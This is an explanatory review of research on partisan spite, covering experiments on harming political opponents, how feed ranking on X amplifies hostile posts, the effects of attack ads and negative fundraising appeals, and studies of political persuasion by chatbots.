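Some partisans will even harm their own side to avoid helping the other. Gershon and Fridman (2022), in *Individuals prefer to harm their own group rather than help an opposing group*, told 797 Americans and 393 Britons that they were about to donate to organizations on both sides of a dispute, such as abortion, gun control or party politics. Half the participants had to either add $1 to the opposing side's donation or take $1 from their own side's. About 74% of them took the dollar from their own side. Most of those who did so did not think the dollar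 was worth more to their opponents, since participants generally believed their own side used money more effectively.

The other half chose between two welcome changes, adding $1 to their own side or taking $1 from the other. If the first group had been acting out of spite, most of this group should have chosen to take money from their opponents, but 72.5% chose to help their own side instead.

No fixed values of a and b, the weights on the two sides' money, can explain both results. Someone who takes a dollar from their own side to avoid giving one to opponents must dislike the opponents' gain more than their own side's loss, so −b is greater than a. Someone who adds a dollar to their own side instead of taking one from opponents must have a greater than −b. Gershon and Fridman assigned people to the two choices at random, so both groups should have had the same mix of preferences. Yet nearly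 three-quarters of the first group took from their own side, and nearly three-quarters of the second group added to it.

In a second experiment, on abortion, the 268 participants were willing to take an average of $3.85 from their own side's donation to avoid adding $1 to the other's. The median was only $1.50. The average was higher because 28% of participants gave up the entire $10.

Gershon and Fridman explain these findings by identity. In their account, people choose what best expresses who they are, and supporting something expresses more than opposing it. Giving a dollar to one's own side is therefore the most loyal choice and giving a dollar to the other side the most disloyal, while taking a dollar from either side expresses less about identity. Partisans who want to feel like good Democrats or good Republicans will give to their own side and avoid giving to the other, whether or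 not they want anyone to suffer.

Several experiments tested the identity account. In one, 393 partisans were asked which option would make them feel like a worse Democrat or Republican. Their answers predicted their choices well, while their beliefs about which side used money better did not. But they answered after choosing, and may have been justifying their choices. In a stronger test, some partisans first wrote about a time when they identified strongly with their party, and others wrote about a typical Monday evening. In the first group, 30% were willing to help the other side, compared with 41% in the second. This supports the identity account, although remembering a moment of party loyalty could also increase dislike of opponents.

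In another test about abortion, some participants read that 70% of people who shared their view had chosen to add money to the opposing side, along with a quotation from one of them: "I care way too much about my cause to take money away from it." The share who helped the other side rose from 39% to 58%. Others read that 70% had taken money from their own side, with a quotation about disliking the other side too much to give it money, but this made no detectable difference.

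A message about caring for one's cause changed many people's choices, and a message about disliking opponents did not. This doesn't show that the positive motive is stronger, because the two messages also encouraged opposite choices. Gershon and Fridman think people already assumed that their side would refuse to help. If so, the second message only told them what they already believed. The experiment does show that people's refusal to help is much easier to change than it would be if they had a settled wish to see opponents suffer.

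The refusal also weakens when the recipients are individuals rather than organizations. Kasper and colleagues repeated the unwelcome choice with individual supporters of each side as recipients and found that 70.2% preferred to help the opponent. Fridman and Gershon (2023), in *Reply to Kasper et al*, then compared both versions among 394 participants. About 33% helped the other side when the recipients were organizations, and 47% did when they were individuals. The two teams agree that people are more willing to help individuals, but disagree about how much more. When the recipients were individuals, participants felt that taking money from someone on their own side undermined their sense of being a good person more than giving money to an opponent did.

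### Helping friends or hurting enemies

The clearest tests let people choose whether to harm the other group while helping their own. The psychologists Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv introduced a game of this kind in 2008. Members of two groups each receive some money, which they can keep or pay into one of two pools. Both pools benefit the player's own group, but one also takes money from the other group. Hurting the other group costs nothing extra, so anyone with a b below zero should prefer the harmful pool. Players put almost all their contributions into the harmless pool.

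Their groups had no history of conflict, and real enemies might behave differently. Weisel and Böhm later used the game with rival football fans and supporters of political parties. Mill and Morgan list more than twenty studies in which hostile discrimination was rare. According to them, the apparent hatred in Weisel and Böhm's experiments was mostly a refusal to help. People refused most often when they objected to the other group's morality.

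People behave similarly at work. McConnell and colleagues hired 1,232 online workers to correct a page of text. For some workers, the text mentioned that the employer's founders had worked for one of the parties. Workers asked for 6.5% less pay to do another job for employers from their own party, but asked for no more than usual from opponents. McConnell and colleagues suggest that people express hostility toward the other party in surveys because doing so has few consequences for them, but hold back at work to protect their reputations.

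### How common is the willingness to harm?

Strong dislike does not seem to be enough to make people harm others. In the five studies in *The Limits of Partisan Prejudice* (Lelkes and Westwood, 2017), partisans avoided members of the other party and wanted special treatment for their own. But those with the strongest disdain for opponents were no more likely to harm them intentionally than those with the least. *Are there still limits* (2018), a note on repeating the research, dates these findings to 2014 and asks whether the limits have since eroded.

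Mill and Morgan, who used the same task throughout, found no systematic change in spite between 2016 and 2021. The 34% in Fetchenhauer and colleagues' game doesn't establish an increase, because the two teams measured different things.

The best way to estimate partisan spite is to subtract the rate at which people harm their own side from the rate at which they harm the other. In Fetchenhauer and colleagues' game, 34.0% harmed an opponent and 8.1% harmed an ally, so at least 26% of participants must have harmed only the opponent. Mill and Morgan's equivalent figure is 6 percentage points. So between about 6% and 26% of partisans will single out an opponent for harm when it is free and anonymous and party labels are visible. Both teams recruited online workers, who may not be typical.

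Whether people harm the other side depends as much on the options they have as on who they are. People did so more often when they had no other way to show which side they were on, and rarely when they could help their own group instead. Those who chose harm often believed that their opponents deserved it.

This evidence shows how many people have a b below zero, but very little about how far below. When harming an opponent is free, even a slightly negative b would lead people to leave the opponent with nothing. Zizzo and Oswald varied the price of burning a stranger's money, but none of the partisan experiments varied the price of harming an opponent in this way. McConnell and colleagues instead varied the price of refusing to help.

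## Does hostile political content spread further than positive content?

Political posts that attack the other side often spread further than friendlier ones on Facebook, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter). But positive posts do better on LinkedIn, and in a detailed experiment on X, users liked and shared the most hostile political posts slightly less often than other political posts.

A hostile post can do well for reasons other than spite. Some readers share an attack because they enjoy seeing their opponents humiliated, but the people under attack also reply in anger. Platforms count both the shares and the replies as engagement, meaning measurable reactions such as views, likes, shares and comments.

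### How a reaction shapes the feed

Most large platforms order posts by how likely each reader is to react to them. Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees With You* describes how this works on X. The system estimates how likely a user is to spend time on a post, repost it or, especially, reply to it. It treats those reactions as a sign of interest and shows the user more posts of the same kind.

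The weight given to each reaction matters a great deal. Suppose a platform values one reply as much as ten likes:

score = chance of a like + 10 × chance of a reply

Suppose a feed ranks posts by a score that counts a reply as much as ten likes. A reader has a 6% chance of liking a post that praises her party and a 0.2% chance of replying to it, so the post scores 0.08. A post attacking her party has a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.12 and appears higher in her feed, although she is less likely to like it. If a reply counted the same as a like, the post praising her party would score 0.062 and appear above the attack, which would score 0.03.

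If a reader replies to a hostile political post, the system raises its estimate that she will reply to similar posts and shows her more of them. Authors see which posts do well and may write more like them. This loop can break if readers don't react more to hostile posts, if the platform doesn't promote posts that get those reactions, or if seeing more hostility doesn't change what people feel or write.

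### Do readers react more to hostility?

Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed about 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Users shared posts about the other party roughly twice as often as posts about the author's own party. Each extra word referring to the other party, such as the name of one of its politicians, raised the odds of a share by 67%. This was nearly five times the effect of negative emotional words, which suggests the target of a post mattered more than its tone.

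Words about the other party also predicted "angry" reactions on Facebook, while words about one's own party predicted "love" reactions. Posts about one's own party were shared less, however. The researchers counted words, and a post can name the other party without attacking it.

*Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), an earlier study by Brady and colleagues, found a similar advantage for moral language in 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each word with both a moral and an emotional meaning raised a tweet's expected number of retweets by about 20%. Such tweets spread mostly among people with similar politics. The word list included positive terms as well as condemnations, so the result doesn't show that hostile tweets spread further than positive ones.

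In *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared hostile and positive content more directly. They collected 397,897 videos that 7 Korean and 16 American news channels posted on YouTube in 2024. AI classifiers labelled the moral emotions in each video's title and thumbnail, including condemnation of others, praise for others and sympathy for those who suffer. For condemnation, the classifiers' labels matched human labels about 88% of the time in Korean and 83% in English.

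Videos that condemned someone received more views, likes and comments in both countries, and the difference was largest for comments. No other moral emotion, including praise, predicted more likes and comments. But news channels condemn people when something scandalous has happened, and the scandal may attract an audience by itself. The target may also be a criminal or a company rather than a political party.

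### What X's ranking amplified, and whether users wanted it

Even if readers react more to hostile posts, they will see more of them only if the ranking favors posts that get those reactions. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, by comparing the tweets that its engagement-based ranking chose for users with the tweets those users would have seen if the newest came first.

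The ranking amplified partisanship and hostility toward the out-group by 0.24 standard deviations each. This is a small effect by the usual conventions, though regular users experience it every day. Users said the hostile tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer the political tweets the ranking picked for them.

The researchers also asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one they were shown, and used the answers to build an experimental timeline. This timeline contained fewer hostile tweets than Twitter's own, mainly because it had fewer attacks on the reader's side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed roughly the same.

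This asymmetry is better evidence about spite than the amplification is. When users could state their preferences, they screened out insults to themselves but kept insults to their opponents. Some may have enjoyed those insults, while others may have thought the criticism was true or important.

A newer audit, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), found a similar tilt on X. The For You feed, which X's algorithm ranks, contained significantly more toxic, polarizing and political posts than the chronological Following feed. It amplified right-leaning posts by more than 22% for left-leaning users and reduced left-leaning posts by 17% for right-leaning users, so X was not simply giving each side more of what it agreed with.

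Angry replies may explain part of this. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American X users in September and October 2024. The accounts they followed tended to post material that matched their stated values, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify material that clashed with those values. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but appeared to have an outsized influence on the feed. People often replied to posts they disagreed with, and then saw more such posts.

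The pattern was stronger among Democrats. Epstein told 404 Media that X might have more right-wing content, or that Democrats might argue more with posts they dislike. The study was observational, so it can't show which explanation is right.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, acknowledged the problem but said X had since fixed it. He called the system's prediction of replies the largest contributor to ragebait, content made to attract attention by provoking anger. X then gave that prediction 15 times as much weight for posts by friends, which Bier said reduced ragebait roughly tenfold. If so, much of the hostility on X came from one adjustable setting, and findings from 2024 may no longer describe the platform.

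### What happens when the feed changes?

Audits only show what people see. To learn how it affects them, researchers need to change the feed, which used to require the platform's cooperation. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) did this without X's cooperation, using a browser extension that reordered the For You feed as it loaded.

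They recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans during the summer of the 2024 presidential campaign. Two-thirds were Democrats, and at least 5% of every participant's feed was about politics or social issues. A small AI model first picked out the political posts. An LLM, GPT-3.5 Turbo, then checked each of these for eight attitudes:

- dislike of opposing partisans
- support for undemocratic practices
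- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- reluctance to have personal contact with opposing partisans
- skepticism toward facts that favour the other party's worldview

If a post expressed at least four of the eight, the researchers classified it as expressing "antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity". Such posts, called hostile posts below, made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the feed changed.

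The experiment lasted ten days. For the first three, the extension didn't change the order of posts. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group. For another group, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, either near the top or further down. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds weren't changed.

Participants rated their feelings toward the other party's supporters in surveys before and after the experiment, and also answered short questions that appeared among the posts. The published article reports both shifts in warmth as more than 2 degrees on the 100-degree feeling thermometer. The table has the more exact figures from the preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024).

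| Difference from the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth toward the out-party, after the experiment | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| Warmth toward the out-party, while scrolling | +3.24 degrees | −2.56 degrees |
| Anger while scrolling (0 to 100) | −5.05 points | +5.13 points |
| Sadness while scrolling (0 to 100) | −3.68 points | +4.38 points |

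Democrats and Republicans responded similarly. About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in warmth after the experiment runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, and the interval for the loss runs from 0.17 to 4.79. When the researchers included everyone who completed the final survey, the estimates fell slightly, to a gain of 1.87 degrees and a loss of 2.24.

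Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of these shifts to about three years of change in American affective polarization. Their study doesn't show how long the shifts last, because the final survey took place the day after the experiment ended. By then, the differences in anger and sadness had disappeared.

A 23% increase in hostile posts changed feelings about as much as a 91% reduction did. Adding hostility to a feed may have a stronger effect than removing it, but the intervals are so wide that the similarity could be a coincidence. Both changes affected how coldly people felt but not their willingness to harm.

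### The most hostile posts drew no extra engagement

Another finding in the preprint fits poorly with the idea that hostility drives engagement. Before the extension changed anything, participants shared 0.66% of the hostile posts they saw and 0.67% of other political posts. They liked 4.6% of the hostile posts and 5.2% of the others. They engaged less with non-political posts, sharing 0.48% and liking 4.3%.

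These figures don't necessarily contradict Rathje and colleagues. A post that mocks the other party but expresses only one or two of the eight attitudes falls into the "other political" group, so the comparison is between extremely hostile posts and a mixture of neutral and mildly hostile ones. The comparison also leaves out replies, and in the YouTube study, outrage had its largest effect on comments.

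The two studies also measured sharing differently. Piccardi and colleagues calculated how often people shared a post once they had seen it, whereas Rathje and colleagues counted a post's total shares, which also depend on how many people see it. Suppose 200,000 people see a hostile post and 0.66% share it, while 100,000 people see a milder one and 0.67% share it. The hostile post gets 1,320 shares and the milder one gets 670, even though people who saw the hostile post were no more likely to share it.

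A ranking system could give hostile posts a larger audience simply because they are political. Piccardi and colleagues suspect that this happens on X because the ranking favours posts that attract engagement, political posts attract more of it, and many political posts are hostile.

### Would platforms lose attention without hostility?

If hostility holds people's attention, they should spend less time on a platform that reduces it. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reported that participants in the X experiment who saw less hostile feeds spent less time on the site and gave fewer likes, but in the preprint these differences could easily be due to chance. People who saw fewer hostile posts spent 42.2 minutes a day on X, compared with 46.8 in their control group. But people who saw more hostile posts also spent less time than their control group, 41.3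 minutes compared with 44.4.

*Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar result from an earlier laboratory test of the eight-attitude classifier. Partisans each saw one of several versions of a political feed. Those whose feed placed hostile posts lower expressed less animosity than those who saw an engagement-ranked feed (about 69 versus 75 on the study's measure). All groups spent a little over five minutes reading, with no significant difference between them.

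In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Users spent less time on these sites and saw fewer advertisements. On Facebook, time fell by about 9%, according to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). Users made up for some of the lost time by spending longer on other sites, such as Reddit.

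An important difference between the two methods is that Piccardi and colleagues moved posts but removed none, so a determined reader could still scroll down to them, as Northeastern Global News explains in *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*. Toxicity is also a broader category than partisan hostility, since it includes personal harassment unrelated to politics.

The largest test so far found small effects that varied by platform. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five alternative ranking algorithms that altered their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for six months during the 2024 election. On average, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. These results suggest that platforms could reduce hostility with little loss of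 use, even if they profit from it.

### Do people learn to post hostility?

People might post more hostile content because their audience rewards it. Brady and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, using 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. People were more likely to express outrage later when their outraged tweets had received more likes and shares than usual. In experiments on a simulated platform, participants also learned to choose outraged posts when those posts earned more likes.

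People in politically extreme networks expressed more outrage overall but responded less to feedback. Their outrage may already have become a habit, or they may have had stronger convictions to begin with. The study examined outrage rather than spite, and someone who learns that outrage earns likes may care more about winning their friends' approval than about making their enemies suffer.

Seeing hostile posts seems to affect people differently from being rewarded for posting them. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a later experiment by Brady's team. An engagement-ranked feed made users think that people in their network were more hostile to the other side, particularly after the election. Users also underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. But the feed did not significantly change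 what users posted, liked or shared.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found the opposite in their experiment. According to ProMarket, people's own posts became less toxic after the extension hid other users' toxic posts. Hiding nearly all visible toxicity may be a stronger treatment than changing how a feed ranks it. Some of the drop in toxicity may also have come from people no longer seeing posts they would have answered angrily.

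### Why do people share attacks on their opponents?

Data on shares can't show why people share, so Osmundsen and colleagues combined them with a survey in *Partisan Polarization Is the Primary Psychological Motivation behind Political Fake News Sharing on Twitter* (2021). They linked the psychological profiles of more than 2,300 American Twitter users to the news stories those users had shared. They then compared three explanations for sharing false political news: ignorance, a wish to disrupt society, and partisanship.

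The evidence contradicted the idea that people share false stories out of ignorance. It gave some support to the idea that they want to cause disruption, but partisanship was the strongest explanation. People who reported hating their political opponents were the most likely to share false stories, and they favoured stories they could use to disparage the other side. The same motives drove the sharing of partisan news from credible outlets.

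This comes closer to evidence of spite than any other work on sharing. But people may share a damaging story, just as they may vote, either to hurt opponents or to beat them, and the act doesn't show which. And because sharing takes almost no effort, even a slightly negative b could be enough to prompt it.

### Why positive posts win on LinkedIn

The results depend heavily on the platform, as LinkedIn shows. In *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) analysed 995,629 posts of at least 50 words by 420,288 authors. An AI detector scored each post from 0 to 1 for how heavily an AI had written or edited it. The researchers compared posts by the same author so that differences in authors' popularity would not skew the results.

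By Wu and colleagues' estimates, a fully positive post would get roughly 35% more reactions and comments combined than an otherwise similar neutral one, but only about 20% more comments. Positive emotion seems to earn approval more easily than it starts conversations, so a platform that gave extra weight to comments would reduce the advantage of positive posts.

Posts with more AI writing also received more engagement, with each 0.1 rise in the AI score associated with a 1.5% increase. Greater length accounted for 59.9% of this association and fewer links for another 34.0%, so it was not due to a more effective emotional appeal. A post twice as long as the author's others received 24% more engagement, while a post with a link received 17% less than one without. Requests to comment, share or follow explained only a small part of the association.

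AI-assisted posts were very slightly less positive than the same authors' other posts, which tended to reduce their engagement. Once the researchers accounted for length, links, tone and other features, AI writing was no longer detectably related to overall engagement. This suggests that authors who used AI gained attention through format rather than by stirring up feelings of any kind. The study can't show that AI caused the gains, because people may have used it for posts that would have done well anyway.

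LinkedIn users have good reasons to avoid partisan fights. They post under their professional identities, and their bosses and customers may be reading, so an insult that strangers on X would applaud could lose them a job. Politics is also a minor subject on LinkedIn. It accounted for 5.9% of posts by the people who used AI least and 1.6% of posts by those who used it most. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X, it made up 32% of what participants saw.

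The platforms also reward different behaviour. A system that weights replies heavily will favour posts that people want to argue with. One that favours posts from friends may show the same users far fewer of those arguable posts, as Bier says happened on X. Publishers who earn money from views, and companies that train AI models on audience reactions, therefore learn partly from these design choices and not only from what people feel.

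### Attention is not persuasion

A comment on a post attacking a political opponent may come from a supporter of the attack, an offended opponent or someone correcting a mistake, and even the supporters may have held the same opinion before reading the post. Researchers have to ask people what they think before and after using a feed to find out whether it changes their minds.

*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment in 2023 that randomly assigned American users of X to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction, but it did not detectably change affective polarization. By contrast, when Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts up or down the feed, users' feelings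 toward the other party changed but their engagement did not detectably change.

Stray and colleagues' alternative algorithms narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by 1.5 degrees over six months. The algorithms had no detectable effect on empathy for the other side or on support for partisan violence, and users reported more negative experiences on social media.

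## Do attacks on the other party change votes, donations or turnout?

Attacks on a political opponent rarely win votes, and they tend to make the attacker less popular. They sometimes prompt supporters to donate or turn out, though often no more than a positive message would. Nearly all the evidence concerns messages that people wrote, so it provides a baseline for judging persuasive chatbots and AI-made attack ads.

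A campaign speaks to supporters who may not bother to vote or donate, undecided people who have yet to choose a side, and opponents who would have to switch sides. An attack that rouses supporters could easily put off the other two groups.

### Attacks hurt the attacker as well as the target

Many campaigns behave as if attacks work. In the 2006 congressional elections, 83% of the ads from the Democrats' campaign committee and 89% of those from the Republicans' were negative. *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, 2007) tested whether attacks work by combining 294 findings from 111 studies. Each finding compares a negative ad or campaign with a positive, neutral or less negative one.

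They expressed the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ. If ratings of a candidate had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, an effect of 0.2 would be 5 points.

| Outcome | Findings | Average effect of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the ad | 21 | up 0.35 |
| Knowledge about the campaign | 15 | up 0.07 |
| Opinion of the target | 31 | down 0.14 |
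| Opinion of the attacker | 40 | down 0.21 |
| Intention to vote for the attacker | 27 | no detectable change |
| Actual votes for the attacker | 16 | no detectable change |
| Intention to turn out | 21 | no detectable change |
| Actual turnout | 36 | up 0.03 |
| Trust in government | 11 | down 0.07 |

People remember attacks better and think less of the target afterwards, as consultants expect. But they also think less of the attacker, in 33 of 40 findings. Polarization Research Lab's *What the research shows* concludes that the attacker loses more than the target. Lau and colleagues are more cautious, because only ten studies measured both losses and their results varied too much to settle the question. On votes, 12 of 43 findings favoured the attacker at all.

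They also looked for conditions under which attacks work better, such as when a challenger attacks an incumbent, and found none that held up. Attacks seemed to raise turnout among partisans and lower it among independents, but only nine studies addressed this, and the difference could be due to chance.

Attackers face a further risk in races with more than two candidates, because voters put off by a quarrel can choose someone else. Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari (2020), in *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning*, ran a field experiment during an Italian mayoral election and found that an attack strongly boosted the third main candidate, who had no part in it.

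### Tests of real advertisements

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020) reports 59 experiments that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran on 34,000 Americans during the 2016 presidential campaign. Participants watched either one or two of 49 professional campaign ads, most of them attacks, or an ad for car insurance. On average, a campaign ad moved vote intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

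Coppock and colleagues conclude that attack ads and promotional ads work about equally well, but their evidence is firmer for candidates' ratings than for vote intentions. On a five-point rating scale, the effects of the two kinds of ad differed by only 0.02 points. Attack ads shifted vote intentions by 2.8 percentage points more than promotional ads did, but this estimate is so imprecise that the true difference could be zero or twice as large.

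*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) covers every relevant test that one company ran for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020, with 617 ads and more than 500,000 people. Research assistants rated each ad's tone and whether it tried to stir up anger or enthusiasm. The average ad shifted vote choice by between 0.8 and 2.3 points, depending on the type of election, and many ads were 50% more persuasive than average. But neither a negative tone nor an appeal to anger reliably predicted which ads were more persuasive. Features that helped in one election often didn't help in the next.

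The campaigns chose the tone of their own ads, so this isn't a clean comparison of attacks with praise. Hewitt and colleagues think general theories of persuasion are a poor guide to which ads will work, and their simulations suggest that a Senate campaign should spend 10% to 13% of its media budget on testing ads. A campaign that tests its ads doesn't have to decide in advance whether hostile ones work.

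The ads in this archive all supported Democrats, so Republican viewers were watching ads for the other party. No type of ad worked consistently better than the others, either among Republicans or among other viewers. Independents were somewhat easier to persuade than partisans, a difference that Coppock and colleagues did not find in 2016.

In these tests, people watched a whole ad and answered questions immediately, which probably exaggerates an ad's effect in ordinary life. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (2023), by Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, tested ads under more realistic conditions. For eight months in 2020, an $8.9 million programme of social media ads urged persuadable voters in five battleground states to vote against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden. The ads had no detectable effect on overall turnout. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who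 leaned toward Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned toward Trump, although the fall could be due to chance. Because the programme both attacked Trump and promoted Biden, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

### Why anger might lead to action without changing minds

A supporter who already detests the other party's plans may need only a reason to act today, and anger could supply one. Affective intelligence theory, an influential account of emotion in politics, holds that anger and enthusiasm strengthen people's motivation to carry on as they are, whereas fear makes them pause and look for information. If so, anger helps people act on opinions they already hold, and fear is more likely to make them reconsider.

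*Election night's alright for fighting* (Valentino, Brader and colleagues, 2011) tested whether anger has a special role in political participation. Participants wrote about something they recalled from the last presidential campaign that had made them angry, anxious or enthusiastic, then answered questions about taking part in politics. Anger mobilized people more than anxiety or enthusiasm did. The researchers found the same pattern in a survey of the 2008 electorate and in national election studies from 1980 to 2004.

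Most research of this kind relies on what people say they did or will do. Phillips and Plutzer (2023), in *Reassessing the Effects of Emotions on Turnout*, instead matched 2,393 survey respondents to official voting records and checked whether emotions reported 3 to 15 months before the 2018 midterm elections predicted who voted. After they accounted for voting in 2016, worry predicted turnout, but anger did not detectably predict it.

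Part of the explanation is that angry people are more likely to say they voted when they didn't. Among respondents who voted in neither election, the estimated chance of claiming to have voted in 2018 was 23% at a middling level of anger and 36% at the maximum. The increase was larger for enthusiasm, from 31% to 55%. An evaluator who asked people whether a message had made them vote could therefore count angry or enthusiastic nonvoters as voters.

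What people are angry about may also matter. Phillips and Plutzer randomly assigned some respondents to be asked what made them proud or angry in American politics, and others to be asked the same about the news. The table shows how much predicted turnout rose as each emotion increased from a middling level to its maximum.

| Question asked about | Anger | Worry | Enthusiasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 7 points | 7 points | 3 points |
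| The news | 0 to 1 point | 2 to 4 points | 2 to 5 points |

Only the effects of anger and worry in the politics group were statistically significant, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The researchers did not make anyone angry, so these results are only correlations. Anger about politics also isn't always anger at the other party. About one in five respondents named Trump as a source of anger or worry, but others mentioned gridlock, corruption or the role of money.

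Anger's effect probably depends on how soon a person can act on it. Someone who reads an infuriating email in June can donate within minutes but has to wait until November to vote. If so, hostility is most likely to work in fundraising.

### Hostile and positive appeals for the same act

Few studies have randomly sent people either a negative or a positive appeal for the same act. Four field experiments did, and two of them used direct attacks on the other side.

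The largest study was an email experiment by Lawall, Turnbull-Dugarte and colleagues (2025), reported in *Negative political identities and costly political action*. During Britain's 2019 general election, they worked with a party that opposed Brexit and randomly divided 89,941 of its supporters into five groups. One group received no email. The other four received nearly identical donation requests, which appealed either to something supporters were for or to something they were against.

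Barton, Castillo and Petrie (2016), in *Negative campaigning, fundraising, and voter turnout*, sent letters to likely Democratic voters on behalf of two candidates for a county legislature. Some letters described the candidate's qualifications, and others described the faults of the opponent and the Republican Party. Barton and colleagues also summarize the other two experiments, in which Miller and Krosnick tested fundraising for abortion rights and Arceneaux and Nickerson tested campaign phone calls.

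| Experiment | Negative appeal | Positive appeal | Result of the negative appeal, compared with the positive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawall and colleagues, party emails | Defeat the out-party | Help the in-party win | No detectable difference in donors (0.1 points lower) |
| Lawall and colleagues, Brexit emails | Stop Brexit | Remain in the EU | 0.5 points more donors |
| Barton and colleagues | The opponent's faults | The candidate's strengths | No detectable difference in donors; turnout 3.8 points higher |
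| Miller and Krosnick | A threat to abortion rights | An opportunity for abortion rights | More donors and larger donations |
| Arceneaux and Nickerson | Policy outcomes in a negative light | Policy outcomes in a positive light | No detectable difference in turnout |

The email that attacked the other party is the closest of these to an appeal to partisan spite, and it did no better than a cheerful email or no email at all. The "Stop Brexit" email did better. In the week after it went out, 398 of its roughly 18,000 recipients donated, compared with 352 in the group that received no email, but by the usual standard that difference could be due to chance. The email raised no detectable extra money, and only people who had never donated before responded to it.

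Stopping Brexit and remaining in the EU are the same outcome, so comparing these two emails isolates the effect of negative wording unusually well. Lawall and colleagues attribute the result to dislike of people on the other side, since by 2019 many Britons identified more strongly with a side on Brexit than with a party. But the negative email asked readers to stop a policy, so a donor could have responded out of worry about her job rather than dislike of Leave voters.

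Barton and colleagues' letters brought in too few donations to compare. Eleven people gave after a positive letter and nine after a negative one. Democrats who received a negative letter voted at about the same rate as those who received no letter, while those who received a positive letter were about 5 points less likely to vote. The negative letter therefore did better than the positive one only because the positive one lowered turnout. Most of that drop came from the more Democratic of the two districts, where a reassuring letter may have persuaded people that their candidate would win without them.

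The negative letter also made readers like the candidate less, which turnout figures don't show. The researchers found this before the experiment, when they tried the letters on 24 Democrats from another area. Several said they would probably vote for him anyway, one of them reluctantly. Supporters may forgive an attack that undecided voters would not, and none of the letters in the experiment went to undecided voters or Republicans.

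Miller and Krosnick found the clearest success for a negative appeal, but their message warned donors that they could lose something they valued, so it appealed to a sense of threat rather than to spite. None of the four teams tested whether readers gave or voted because they wanted the other side to suffer.

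## Do persuasive chatbots gain from stirring up hostility?

Chatbots can change political opinions within minutes, and the most persuasive ones have done so by politely presenting many facts. Experiments so far have found no evidence that provoking anger works better, but none randomly assigned chatbots to appeal to spite. In most of them, the chatbot tried to persuade people who disagreed with it, and those people are unlikely to enjoy an attack on their own side. It is still unknown whether expressing contempt for the other side would help a chatbot get supporters to act.

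### Facts beat other tactics at changing opinions

In the largest experiment, published in *Science* in 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 LLMs. The model argued for one of 707 political positions, and participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

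Each model received one of eight prompts at random, described in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a preprint of the study. One prompt instructed the model to supply facts and evidence. Five others each gave it a different tactic: telling stories, mentioning that similar people agreed, connecting the position to the participant's moral values, listening at length before arguing, or borrowing techniques from debates in the British Parliament. Another let the model mix all of these, and the last instructed it only to be as persuasive as possible.

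The prompt that asked for facts moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the prompt that suggested no strategy. The next-best prompt beat the no-strategy prompt by only 1.4 points. The prompts to listen first and to appeal to moral values both did worse than the no-strategy prompt.

To find out why, the researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation. When prompted to give facts, one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

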